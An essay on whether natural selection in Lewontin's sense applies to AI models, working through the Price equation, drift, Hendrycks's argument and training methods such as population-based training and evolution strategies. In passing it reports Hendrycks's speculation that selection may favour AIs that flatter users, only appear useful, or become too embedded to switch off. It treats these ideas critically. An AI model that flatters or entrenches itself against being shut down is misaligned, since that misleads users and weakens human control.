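# Whether natural selection acts on AI systems, and on which units

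## What must be true for natural selection to take place?

Natural selection is a process in which a population changes because its members differ in a heritable trait that affects how much they reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made the idea public in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length in *On the Origin of Species* a year later. In one of Darwin's examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their offspring have long legs too, so over many generations long legs spread through the population without anybody intending it.

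Samuel Butler applied the idea of natural selection to machines in 1863. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, he speculated that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine?*. People now commonly say that AI systems "evolve" and that markets "select" some of them over others. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the theory applies to AI in earnest, and philosophers and biologists have since disputed how literally to take the idea.

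People debating whether natural selection acts on AI systems often conflate three claims: that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, that selection rather than design explains their traits, and that selection will make them self-serving. Each claim needs its own evidence. A population can meet the minimal conditions even when its designers account for nearly everything about its members, and selection can greatly change a population without making its members selfish, as dog breeding shows.

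### Lewontin's three conditions

Most authors start from a list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness).

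The same review describes a simple case that shows why each is needed. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme copied the template and then the copies, occasionally making mistakes. Some of these mistakes produced molecules that multiplied faster than the original under particular conditions. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With that chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes.

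At those rates, a mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand makes up half the mixture after about 39 minutes, provided the building blocks last. This would not happen if any one of the conditions were missing. If the enzyme never made mistakes, every molecule would be the same, so no kind could be copied faster than another. If the copies of resistant molecules were no more resistant than other copies, resistant molecules would still leave more copies, but resistance would stay as rare as the mistakes that cause it. Without the inhibitor, the two kinds would double at the same speed, so selection would not change their proportions. Fitness therefore depends on the environment as well as the variant.

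Lewontin later restated the list in the form most people now have in mind. As quoted in Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the conditions are that members of a species vary in their traits; offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations. The important change is that the trait has to be heritable, rather than fitness, as in the 1970 version. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, height is heritable, and the environment then changes so that height no longer makes a difference, the population will be taller than it was even though fitness did not pass from parent to child.

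Neither version requires much of what people associate with natural selection. Genes aren't necessary, since Lewontin asked only for a correlation between parent and offspring and allowed that culture could supply it. Nor is a struggle over scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. New variants need not arise at random. Lewontin also set no condition on who does the selecting. His conditions can be met by blind selection, in which no agent chooses variants with a result in view, or by selection under human control, in which people decide what to copy, as breeders do. Some theorists prefer to begin from replicators, the things whose structure passes on in copies, and interactors, the things that meet the environment as a whole. The question about AI makes sense only because the conditions are so general,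 but their generality also means that a yes would establish less than it may seem to.

Fitness is better measured by the rate of reproduction per unit of time than by the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that both split in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every cell has exactly two offspring, but A takes over because it multiplies by 2 each day and B by only about 1.41. Culling is a harder case for the definitions, because nobody reproduces, but disease kills B individuals faster than A individuals, so the mix changes. Godfrey-Smith regards this as a fragment of natural selection and chooses not to draw a sharp border around it. Software can stay in use for years without leaving a descendant, so it makes sense for the fitness of AI systems to include staying in use and serving as the basis for successors, as well as leaving copies.

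A more serious problem is that a population can meet all three conditions and still not change. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, a population has three short individuals (height 1) and three tall ones (height 2). Five of the six leave one offspring each, of the same height as the parent. The sixth, a tall one, leaves seven, of which four are tall and three short. Height varies, tall individuals leave more offspring on average, and tall parents have taller offspring on average, so all three conditions hold. But six of the twelve offspring are short and six are tall, the same proportions as before, because the individual that reproduced most passed on its height least reliably.

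### The Price equation

Cases like this require accounting separately for who reproduces and for what the descendants are like. George Price (1970) introduced a method for doing this. He noted that it also covers selection without genes, such as when students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ.

*The 'algebra of evolution'*, a study of body mass in wild birds, explains the reasoning behind the Price equation. A population's average for any trait depends on how common each kind of member is and on the trait's value within each kind. The average can therefore change only if the kinds become more or less common or the values within them shift. In Price's terms, the change in a trait's mean equals the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, plus the average transmission change. Relative fitness is a variant's rate of copying divided by the population's average rate. The covariance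 is positive if members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, negative if they tend to have lower fitness, and zero if there is no overall tendency. Transmission change is the difference in the trait between a parent and its successors, whether it comes from copying errors or deliberate redesign, and parents with more successors count more in the average.

The derivation takes a few lines; Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in full. Let qᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to variant i, zᵢ its trait value and wᵢ its relative fitness, so that the average of w is 1. After one round the descendants of variant i make up a share qᵢwᵢ, and their trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new mean minus the old mean is

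Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

which rearranges to

Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket is the average of w times z, minus the average of w (which is 1) times the average of z. That is the definition of covariance. Writing E for an average over the population, the result is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

For the six individuals above, the first term is +0.25 and the second −0.25.

The share qᵢwᵢ counts descendants by ancestry, not by resemblance, as Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. This matters a lot for anything that people redesign, because a successor that no longer resembles its parent still counts as that parent's descendant, and the whole difference between them goes into the second term.

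In a hypothetical example, two variants of a chatbot differ in how often they refuse requests. Companies run many deployments of each variant, and each deployment is one copy working for a customer.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of deployments at the start | 60% | 40% |
| Requests refused | 20% | 50% |
| Copies made per deployment | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Relative fitness | 1.25 | 0.625 |
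| Share of deployments afterwards | 75% | 25% |

The average refusal rate at the start is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50, or 32%. The average deployment produces 1.2 copies, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5/1.2 and 0.75/1.2. If all copies are exact, the average afterwards is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 50, or 27.5%. The covariance term is therefore −4.5 percentage points, which is the entire change.

Suppose the developer also retrains every successor to refuse 10 percentage points more requests than its parent did. A's successors refuse 30% of requests, B's refuse 60%, and the average is 37.5%. Selection still contributes −4.5 points, but the developer's design adds 10 points through transmission change, so refusals rise even though the market favoured the variant that refuses less. If the retraining had added 4.5 points instead, the average would have stayed at 32%, and anyone who looked only at averages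 would have concluded that there was no selection.

An older and more famous result follows as a special case. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. To get a version of it, let the trait be fitness itself and let transmission change nothing. The second term vanishes, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

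change in mean fitness = Var(W) / W̄

where W is the plain copying rate and W̄ its average. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness can only rise or stand still, and it goes on rising until only the fittest of the original variants are left. In the chatbot example with exact copies, the variance of the copying rate is 0.135, and 0.135 divided by 1.2 is 0.1125. Average copying does indeed go from 1.2 to 1.3125.

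The theorem does not say that selection always improves a population's fitness, though it is often read that way. If retraining is included again, and each extra point of refusals reduces a variant's copies by 0.025, the rate at which A and B already differ, average copying falls to 1.0625, below where it began. Fisher may never have meant the stronger claim. According to Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, he was isolating the part of the change that selection causes, and protested in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. His version also concerned only the heritable part of the variance. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, shows that the theorem and several other standard results follow from Price's equation under extra assumptions. He considers all of them fundamental, and Price's equation the most fundamental.

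The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield called the equation the equivalent of a tautology, and approvingly quoted Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who had used the same word. Van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer's advice that to win you must score more goals than your opponent. Frank and Gardner both accept that the equation is true by definition. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to know what counts as winning, and that the equation likewise defines selection without predicting what it will do. Forecasting several rounds ahead requires further assumptions about how fitness and transmission behave. This seems right, and it limits what the chatbot example can establish. Anyone can put figures for AI models into the equation, and the two sides will be equal whether or not refusals had anything to do with A's success.

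### Drift

The covariance between refusing and copying could be negative by luck. If the companies that ran A happened to expand that year, it would be just as negative as if refusing had reduced copying. Change in a population's make-up by chance, rather than because of the variants' traits, is called drift, and Queller points out that the covariance term technically includes it.

Drift is strongest in small populations. Suppose two variants are equally good and equally common, and the next generation consists of copies drawn at random. If that generation has ten members, the variants split five to five only about one time in four, and each variant's share typically shifts by 16 percentage points. With ten thousand members, the typical shift is half a percentage point. Every natural population undergoes some drift, so the practical question is usually how much of a change drift accounts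 for.

The philosopher Samir Okasha proposes separating selection from drift by working out how many offspring each individual could be expected to have and treating any departure from that number as drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can hit its expected number by accident. He prefers a simpler test, in which a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait helped cause the differences in reproduction. The test is coarse, but it also identifies traits that spread only because they accompany another trait. Suppose system A refuses fewer requests than system B and is also cheaper to run, and customers care only about price. Then selection acts on price, and the fall in refusals is a by-product.

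Even so, there is not always a clear line between selection and drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a population in which one type leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold years, the other type does the reverse, and warm and cold years are equally likely. The standard models of population genetics must treat this as selection, because each year's weather favours one of the types. A theorist who uses the Price equation and cannot predict the weather may attribute its effects to drift. A change in customers' tastes between two releases of an AI model would raise the same difficulty.

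### How a language model is made, used and retired

Applying these conditions to AI requires some idea of what can be copied. The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that take in text and continue it a fragment of a word at a time.

Engineers begin by choosing a neural network's architecture, which sets how many layers of arithmetic it has and how information moves between them. How the network processes text also depends on its weights, billions of numbers or more, which usually start at random values. During a training run, the program predicts the next fragment in an enormous collection of text, a formula scores how wrong the prediction was, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights. As Frank describes it, the procedure changes each weight according to how the error would respond to a small change in that weight alone. After very many adjustments,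 the developer stops and saves the weights. The architecture, data, objectives and settings make up the training recipe, and two runs of the same recipe from different random starting values give different weights.

A model fresh from this stage continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material: examples of good answers, human or automated ratings of its replies, and tasks with answers that a computer can check. Much of a model's manner, including its readiness to refuse, comes from fine-tuning. Retraining every successor to refuse 10 points more, as in the example, would be ordinary fine-tuning.

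Developers then release the model. Some keep the weights on computers they control and charge for access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Either way, the weights are a file that computers can copy without error, and a popular model runs as many identical copies at once. The release cycle is the time between one version and the next. The next version may be an altered copy of the old weights, made by training them further, or the developer may start again from random values, using a revised recipe and perhaps training data that includes text the old model wrote.

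Companies that build products on a model can change its behaviour without changing its weights. They write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's input. The same model can tutor students or handle complaints, depending on the prompt. If the companies also give the model tools, such as a web browser or software for running code, and let it act over many steps based on the results, the whole system is an agent. An agent consists of weights, a prompt, tools and often stored notes, and its owner can replace each of these separately.

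Eventually the developer retires the model by no longer serving it, and customers move to another. Retirement is less final than death, because the file may remain in storage and the developer can put it back into service. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and they stay in use for as long as somebody runs them.

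## Do AI systems meet the conditions today?

In 2023, Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection would apply to AI agents, mainly ones that did not yet exist. He expected these agents to vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at unequal rates, which he considered "all that is needed for Darwinism to take hold". The AI systems of 2026 have all three properties, although they resemble their predecessors less closely than he suggested.

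He defended variation against a scenario in which a single AI advances so quickly that it takes control before it has any rivals. He thought it more likely that many agents would improve side by side, since armies, companies and private individuals want different things from them. He also argued that variety is useful. For example, a group of models is usually more accurate than any one of them, and a farmer who sows several kinds of seed is less likely to lose the whole field to one disease. But a population can vary even if it doesn't benefit from variety, and AI systems already vary. Several companies sell models that differ in size, price, skill and how readily they refuse requests, and many other developers fine-tune models whose weights are public. The number of systems running overstates this variety, because a million copies with the same weights and prompt are a single variant.

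Hendrycks calls heredity "retention", and he requires only that each generation of AIs copy earlier ones, learn from them or be influenced by them "in any way". In 2026, developers alter existing models, and AIs imitate earlier AIs and write training data for later ones. Even developers who start again from random weights usually reuse an architecture, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks held that retention does not require reproduction. An idea, for example, survives if the next generation of people takes it up, and Google improves its Chrome browser by changing the existing code a little at a time.

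He supported this by saying that the Price equation requires only similarity between one iteration and the next. But the equation holds whether or not successors resemble their predecessors, so it cannot show that heredity is present. Lewontin's later version of the condition is stricter, because offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. A model made by training old weights further will usually meet this condition, but one trained from scratch may not. If competing companies read the same research, buy similar data and copy each other's successful features, a new model could be as much like its rivals as like its own predecessor. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that when improvements pass freely between lineages, the lines of descent tangle and natural selection "loses traction". Today's models therefore do show heredity, but its strength varies,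 and one would have to measure it trait by trait.

Unequal spread is the easiest condition to confirm. Some models handle huge numbers of requests and become the basis for successors, while others find few users and are retired. Hendrycks compared this with ordinary products, where suppliers keep improving what sells and competitors imitate it. He also speculated that an AI might succeed in less welcome ways, by only appearing useful or by being built so deeply into a company's daily operations that nobody wanted to switch it off. The condition is met whether or not he is right about this, because it requires only that some models spread more than others.

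### Browsers, cars and sieves

Hendrycks meant the argument to be general, and he illustrated it with web browsers. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple, static pages. Chrome added features such as video, tabs and extensions, and more people downloaded it, which he treats as propagation. Internet Explorer became slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites, so people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product. His appendix lists ten kinds of things that meet the conditions, including scientific theories, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. Cars, for example, differ in engines, bodies and energy sources, designers draw on earlier patents and blueprints, and reliable or economical designs sell better.

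If cars meet the conditions too, then showing that AI systems meet them tells us very little about AI. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) note in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* that the standard models of selection also describe competing investment portfolios. Havstad (2011) objects in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism* that one general account of natural selection applies equally to a person picking black marbles out of a bowl, or to a sieve that retains particles of a certain size. If reproduction is optional, the sieve also meets Lewontin's conditions, though nobody would say that its contents had evolved in any interesting sense. The particles vary in size, each keeps its size from one shake to the next, and the large ones stay while the small ones fall through.

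Once a sieve has removed the small particles, however, more shaking changes nothing, because no new sizes appear and the remaining particles do not multiply. People keep making new AI models out of successful old ones, so changes can build on each other. This matters for what selection can explain. Razeto-Barry and Frick, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, grant that selection cannot explain the origin of a trait that arises by a single mutation, but argue that it can explain a long sequence of changes that would be extremely unlikely without it. AI models are more like organisms than gravel is, because their changes can accumulate, but changes in car designs can accumulate too.

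Hendrycks replies that cars are not agents. He thinks selection becomes worrying when it acts on things that can behave flexibly and affect the world directly, not whenever something evolves. This is reasonable, but it makes his worry depend mostly on agency. The three conditions hold for both a family car and an AI agent, so they cannot be the reason to worry about one and not the other. The triviality objection therefore does not refute his claim that AI systems meet the conditions, but it does remove most of the claim's significance.

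The conditions also risk being circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that if fitness simply means the number of copies a variant leaves, one must already know that variants leave different numbers of copies to say the conditions are met, and so cannot use the theory to explain that difference. Biologists avoid this by estimating fitness in one period and using the estimates to predict what happens in another. An analyst could do the same for AI models by estimating from one year's usage how many copies a model loses for each extra percentage point of requests it refuses, then predicting the next year's mix of models. This prediction could be tested, but it would be hard to get right because the estimates hold only while the environment stays roughly the same, and every major release changes what customers compare a model with.

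### Selection of a model and selection for a trait

Internet Explorer succeeded partly for reasons other than its quality. Hendrycks mentions that Microsoft made it necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it. The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* applies to such cases. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy he used to illustrate it, which contains balls of different sizes and colours, and platforms with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. When a child shakes the toy, the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, there has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size determines where the balls end up and colour has no effect.

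AI models can meet all of Lewontin's conditions without being selected for how they behave. Suppose a company builds its own model into a word processor that a hundred million people already use, and the model happens to apologise a lot. The number of apologetic deployments soars, so apologising covaries with copying, and the conditions are all met if the model's successors keep the habit. But if the company had installed a curt model, curtness would have spread instead. If competition favoured anything here, it was the company's hold over its customers.

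An appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives stricter conditions for natural selection, taken from Godfrey-Smith. A trait must covary with spreading partly because of the trait's own effects, and successors must retain the variation "without developmental bias", meaning without a systematic push in one direction as parents give rise to offspring. Retraining every new model to be more cautious is such a push, so that case doesn't meet the conditions. Hendrycks offers them as sufficient, not necessary, so a population that fails one may still be undergoing selection, but the conditions can't establish that it is.

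To show that selection favours a trait, a study would have to separate the trait's effect from those of other factors that vary with it. A company could randomly assign customers to one of two versions of a model, with the same price and branding but different in how often they apologise, and see which version people keep using. Overall usage figures are much less informative because they also reflect the model's price, its owner's reputation and the products it comes with.

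### Is selection a cause, a mechanism or a summary?

Selection on AI systems is literal in the sense that the definition applies to them without any analogy to animals, as it does to cars. But people who call it literal often mean that selection is a mechanism in the AI industry that makes some traits common and others rare. Hendrycks, for example, suggests that natural selection may be "a dominant force in AI development". Philosophers disagree about whether selection is a force, or any kind of cause, even among animals.

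Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued in 2002 that natural selection is a statistical summary, and Walsh and colleagues later stated the view more fully. They compare selection with a drop of dye spreading through water. Each molecule is equally likely to move in any direction, but more molecules leave the crowded areas than enter them, so the dye eventually spreads evenly although no diffusive force pushes it outwards. Organisms likewise live, breed and die for all sorts of reasons, and selection is what these events add up to. On this view, differences in the growth rates of traits explain how a population changes but don't cause the change, and whether the population is undergoing selection or drift depends on the model chosen to describe it.

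Roberta Millstein thinks selection is a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she regards it as discriminate sampling, in which differences between individuals affect which of them reproduce, and drift as indiscriminate sampling. Reisman and Forber also argue that selection is a cause, citing experiments in which biologists manipulate selection and the population changes as a result.

If the statistical view is correct, selection cannot overpower AI developers, because it is only what developers, customers and regulators do. If a company wanted a cautious model but could not keep it, the accurate explanation would be that customers left for less cautious competitors, not that selection prevented it. Whether selection was taking place would also have no single answer, since it could depend on whether the analyst grouped models by owner, size or refusal rate. If selection is a cause,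 it could explain why a population of models became less cautious, but this would require evidence that people adopted or dropped models because of their refusals. The model in the word processor would not count, because the sampling was indiscriminate with respect to its behaviour.

The disagreement makes limited difference to AI because Walsh and colleagues apply their thesis only to mathematical models of how trait frequencies change. They accept that the births and deaths of individual organisms have ordinary causes. On either view, the relevant evidence concerns particular decisions to adopt, drop or build on an AI model, and the reasons for them.

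Whether selection is a mechanism is a narrower question. Philosophers who study mechanisms use the word for something whose parts work together in a regular way, such as the process by which a cell makes a protein from a gene. In *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, Skipper and Millstein (2004) concluded that natural selection fits neither of the two leading definitions of a mechanism. As Havstad explains, they thought that selection is not organised in the right way, its stages do not produce one another as the stages of a mechanism should, and it is not regular enough.

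D. Benjamin Barros replied with the example of a shore snail. Crabs crush high-spired shells more easily, so low-spired shells become more common. Barros described this as a mechanism with two levels, the individual snail and the population, and then tried to generalise it. Havstad found that this general version also fits marbles and sieves. She compares natural selection to respiration. Mammals breathe with lungs, fish with gills and insects with openings called spiracles, and each has its own mechanism, but nobody has described a mechanism of respiration in general.

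Saying that selection is acting on AI doesn't specify the mechanism, so it seems right to look at particular cases. Suppose a hospital tests two models on old records and moves its work to the one that makes fewer mistakes. This mechanism has identifiable parts and steps, and if enough buyers do the same, accurate models will become more common. A phone maker's contract to install one developer's model on every phone is also a mechanism, but it need not favour accuracy.

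### Darwinian by degree

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, treats meeting the conditions for natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in a space with several dimensions, with paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution in one region and marginal cases further out. Boudry and Friederich apply this scheme to AI. Their marginal cases include most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not mutate, and empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. They leave open where AI falls on several of the dimensions, but the way developers make and distribute models allows at least a rough placement.

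**Copying fidelity.** In a paradigm case, copying is very accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in the cells of animals, plants and fungi of at most about one per ten billion base pairs copied. A file of 100 billion weights at 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so at one error per ten billion bits, each copy would have about 160 errors. Computers routinely detect and correct such errors, so in practice the copies are identical and copying produces no new variants. Biological reproduction introduces a little novelty as it copies, but AI developers do so in a separate step, when they make a successor. A retrained model may differ from its parent in nearly every weight.

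**Abundance of variation.** Few organisations can afford to train the largest models, so few exist at any time, and chance can strongly affect which ones succeed. Fine-tuned versions are far more numerous. The kind of variation also differs from that in biology. Boudry and Friederich point out that paradigm populations change mostly through small variations and recombinations, while engineers can replace a whole design at once.

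**Smoothness of the fitness landscape.** A fitness landscape is a map of possible variants in which similar variants are neighbours and height represents fitness. If the landscape is smooth, small changes have small effects on fitness, and a population can climb by small steps. If it is rugged, a small change can be disastrous, and a population may get stuck on a low peak. Small changes to a model's weights usually have small effects on what it does, and gradient descent relies on this. Demand probably responds less smoothly to changes in what a model does. A buyer who needs only one model will choose the best, so a slight improvement can win an entire contract and one embarrassing failure can lose it. Ruggedness is less of an obstacle for AI than for animals, though, because an engineer with some understanding of the system can jump from one peak to another.

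How much an AI system's success depends on its intrinsic traits varies a great deal. A programmer who can switch models by editing one line of code will probably choose on quality and price, while an office worker who uses whatever the employer has installed makes no such choice. Even price is only partly intrinsic, since small models are cheaper to run but an owner may also sell at a loss. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (Matthewson 2015) treats competition over reproduction as another core attribute of paradigm cases. Models compete for customers and computer hardware, but two rivals can both gain while the market is growing.

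**Reproductive specialisation.** In most animals, only eggs and sperm carry genes into the next generation. A company that keeps its weights private similarly makes successors from a stored file or a training recipe, while the copies that serve customers leave no descendants. The separation is incomplete if the company trains its next model on those copies' conversations with users. Specialisation is much weaker when weights are published, since anyone who downloads a copy can use it to make a new model.

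AI systems are therefore close to the paradigm in some respects and far from it in others, and there is no agreed way to combine the dimensions. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to a dimension not in this list, which is how much intelligent agents direct the process. They consider current AI systems domesticated, like dogs.

### The example of flattery

A single trait can show how much the three claims about selection differ. Hendrycks thinks that telling users what they want to hear might help an AI spread. Models differ in how much they flatter, and a fine-tuned model is likely to share the habits of the model it came from. If people also keep using flattering models for longer, flattery meets the minimal conditions.

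Selection does not necessarily explain why models flatter. Hendrycks attributes flattery to training, in which people reward answers they believe are right, including answers that agree with their own mistakes. If so, a model would flatter before it had any customers. Competition between models might later make flattery more or less common, but it would not be the original cause. The Price equation would separate the spread of flattering models from changes in how much their successors flatter.

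Hendrycks infers that selection will favour AIs that spread at people's expense. Flattery would be self-serving in this sense if it kept people using a model that gave them bad advice. But if users noticed the bad advice and switched to a blunter model, selection would be just as strong and would make flattery rarer.

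## Is training a form of natural selection?

Selection could still explain any habits that models pick up during training, such as flattery, if training is a form of selection. Gradient descent, the central procedure in training, is not, but developers combine it with other procedures that do select among variants. Reinforcement learning is close enough to selection that whether it qualifies depends on what counts as a copy.

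### One step of gradient descent

A network with a single weight, w, might have an error of (w − 3)², which is lowest when the weight is 3. If the weight is currently 1, the error is 4 and the slope of the error, 2(w − 3), is −4, so a small increase in the weight reduces the error by about four times the size of that increase. The training program moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by the size of the slope times a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.4 and the error falls to 2.56. In a language model, the program does this to billions of weights at once and estimates the slopes from a small random batch of text, which makes each step somewhat noisy.

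There is one network before a training step and one after it. The program calculates how to change the network instead of trying several variants and keeping the best. Two of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, variation and differences in fitness, are therefore not met. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and any trait is zero for a population of one, so the entire improvement is transmission change.

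*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes both natural selection and gradient descent with one formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here θ stands for the traits or weights, f for the push towards better performance, b for biases such as momentum, and ξ for noise. The two processes differ in M, which rescales the push. In natural selection, M reflects how much the members of a population vary, so selection stops changing the population once they are all alike. In ordinary gradient descent, M is a constant, so a single network can keep improving.

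Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, look for the missing variation inside the network. They point out that a new network has far more random weights than its task requires. Some patterns among these weights happen to be useful, and gradient descent strengthens them and weakens the rest. On this view, training is a single round of selection from a large initial stock of patterns that is not replenished. Erden and Faltings think networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one because training, without fresh variation, overwrites patterns already in use.

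In this respect, gradient descent resembles the sieve, which also sorts only once. But unlike a sieve, which leaves its particles unchanged, gradient descent moves weights to values that may not have existed anywhere in the network at the start. The proposal is plausible only to the extent that useful patterns are already present and training mainly amplifies them.

Training several networks does not guarantee lasting variation either, because networks with the same objective tend to converge. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, proposes adding random mutations to a group of models so that some will suit conditions nobody foresaw, even though the mutations make the models worse on average. In his simulations of simple prediction problems, the mutated group contained the best model after about 80% of changes in the environment.

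### Where training does sort variants

Before a long training run, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. In a sweep, they train several networks with different settings and keep whichever does best on a test. This is one round of selection, and the process continues if the next sweep starts from the winning settings. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run. The last checkpoint isn't always the best, and if a developer resumes training from an earlier one, it becomes the ancestor of all the checkpoints that follow.

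Population-based training sorts networks during the training run. In the version that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, many networks learn by gradient descent in parallel. From time to time, a poorly performing network's weights and settings are replaced with copies of a better one's. The program then alters the copied settings at random, and training resumes. Because the copy includes everything the better network has learned, Jaderberg and colleagues compare the method to Lamarckian algorithms, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. The method meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection in their ordinary sense.

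Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to small language models and measured how much selection adds. They trained eight copies of a model on logic puzzles, either independently or as a population in which a model that lagged far behind the best took over the weights of a stronger one. They did this from carefully tuned settings and again from deliberately poor ones. These are the average scores on new puzzles near the end of training:

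| | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent models | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Selection, no mutation of settings | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Selection and mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

The middle row is the most informative because its eight models had the same starting weights and settings, and differed only in the random numbers used during training. Gradient descent turned these random differences into lasting ones. Copying the more successful models was enough to prevent the collapse that the independent models suffered, and it also made the population nearly uniform. With poor settings, the models that did worst and best in validation scored 26.7% and 45.9% on the new puzzles when trained independently, and 69.7% and 70.5% under selection.

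Xu and colleagues also tested whether selection helped only by finding better settings. On a different set of tasks, they combined the settings of the final population and used them to train eight new models. These did better than models trained with the original settings but not as well as the population itself, so inheriting weights mattered too. Each condition involved only one population of eight, so luck may have affected the results. Even so, the experiment shows that the importance of selection can vary widely within one method. Selection added about two percentage points when the settings were good and about thirty when they were bad, and the rest of the improvement came from gradient descent. Software carried out each replacement, but people chose the score that decided it, so the selection was under human control.

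Evolution strategies are harder to classify. In the one-weight example, the program makes two copies with weights of 0.9 and 1.1 and measures their errors, 4.41 and 3.61. The error falls by 0.8 as the weight rises by 0.2, which gives a slope of −4, the same as calculus gave. The program then moves the original weight to 1.4, as before, and throws both copies away.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to train language models of up to 8 billion weights. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight, and scored the copies on an arithmetic puzzle. They then added each copy's noise to the original model, in proportion to how far its score was above or below average. One 8-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning method they tested.

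No copy survives the round, and the next generation descends from a blend of all 30. But the blend moves in proportion to the covariance between a copy's score and its noise, which is the selection term of the Price equation. That seems enough to call the process selection in the minimal sense. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), which used populations of more than a million, proved that in very large networks the update converges to the gradient if the noise is small enough. Scoring random variants and calculating a gradient can therefore produce the same change in the same network, so whether a procedure counts as selection tells us little about the kind of model it produces.

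The weights also drift by chance, because with 30 copies and billions of weights, much of the noise that enters the blend has nothing to do with the score. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way lose earlier abilities, as one would expect if drift disturbs weights that don't affect the score. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this result rests on one model, a small training set, one training task and one other benchmark, so the model may simply have overfitted.

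### The replicator equation

Developers can also sort answers instead of networks. They have a model answer the same question many times, keep the answers that score best, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. If they keep answers in proportion to their scores, and the model learns to match the resulting collection exactly, its behaviour follows the replicator equation, a standard model of selection:

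xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄

A variant's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Suppose a model answers a maths question in three ways, which a developer scores 1, 2 and 4:

| | Bare answer | Answer with a reason | Full solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share at the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative fitness | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Share after one round | 25% | 25% | 50% |
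| Share after two rounds | 9% | 18% | 73% |

The average score at the start is 2, the same as the score of the answer with a reason, so that answer's share doesn't change. In the second round its share falls because the average has risen to 2.75 while its own score is still 2.

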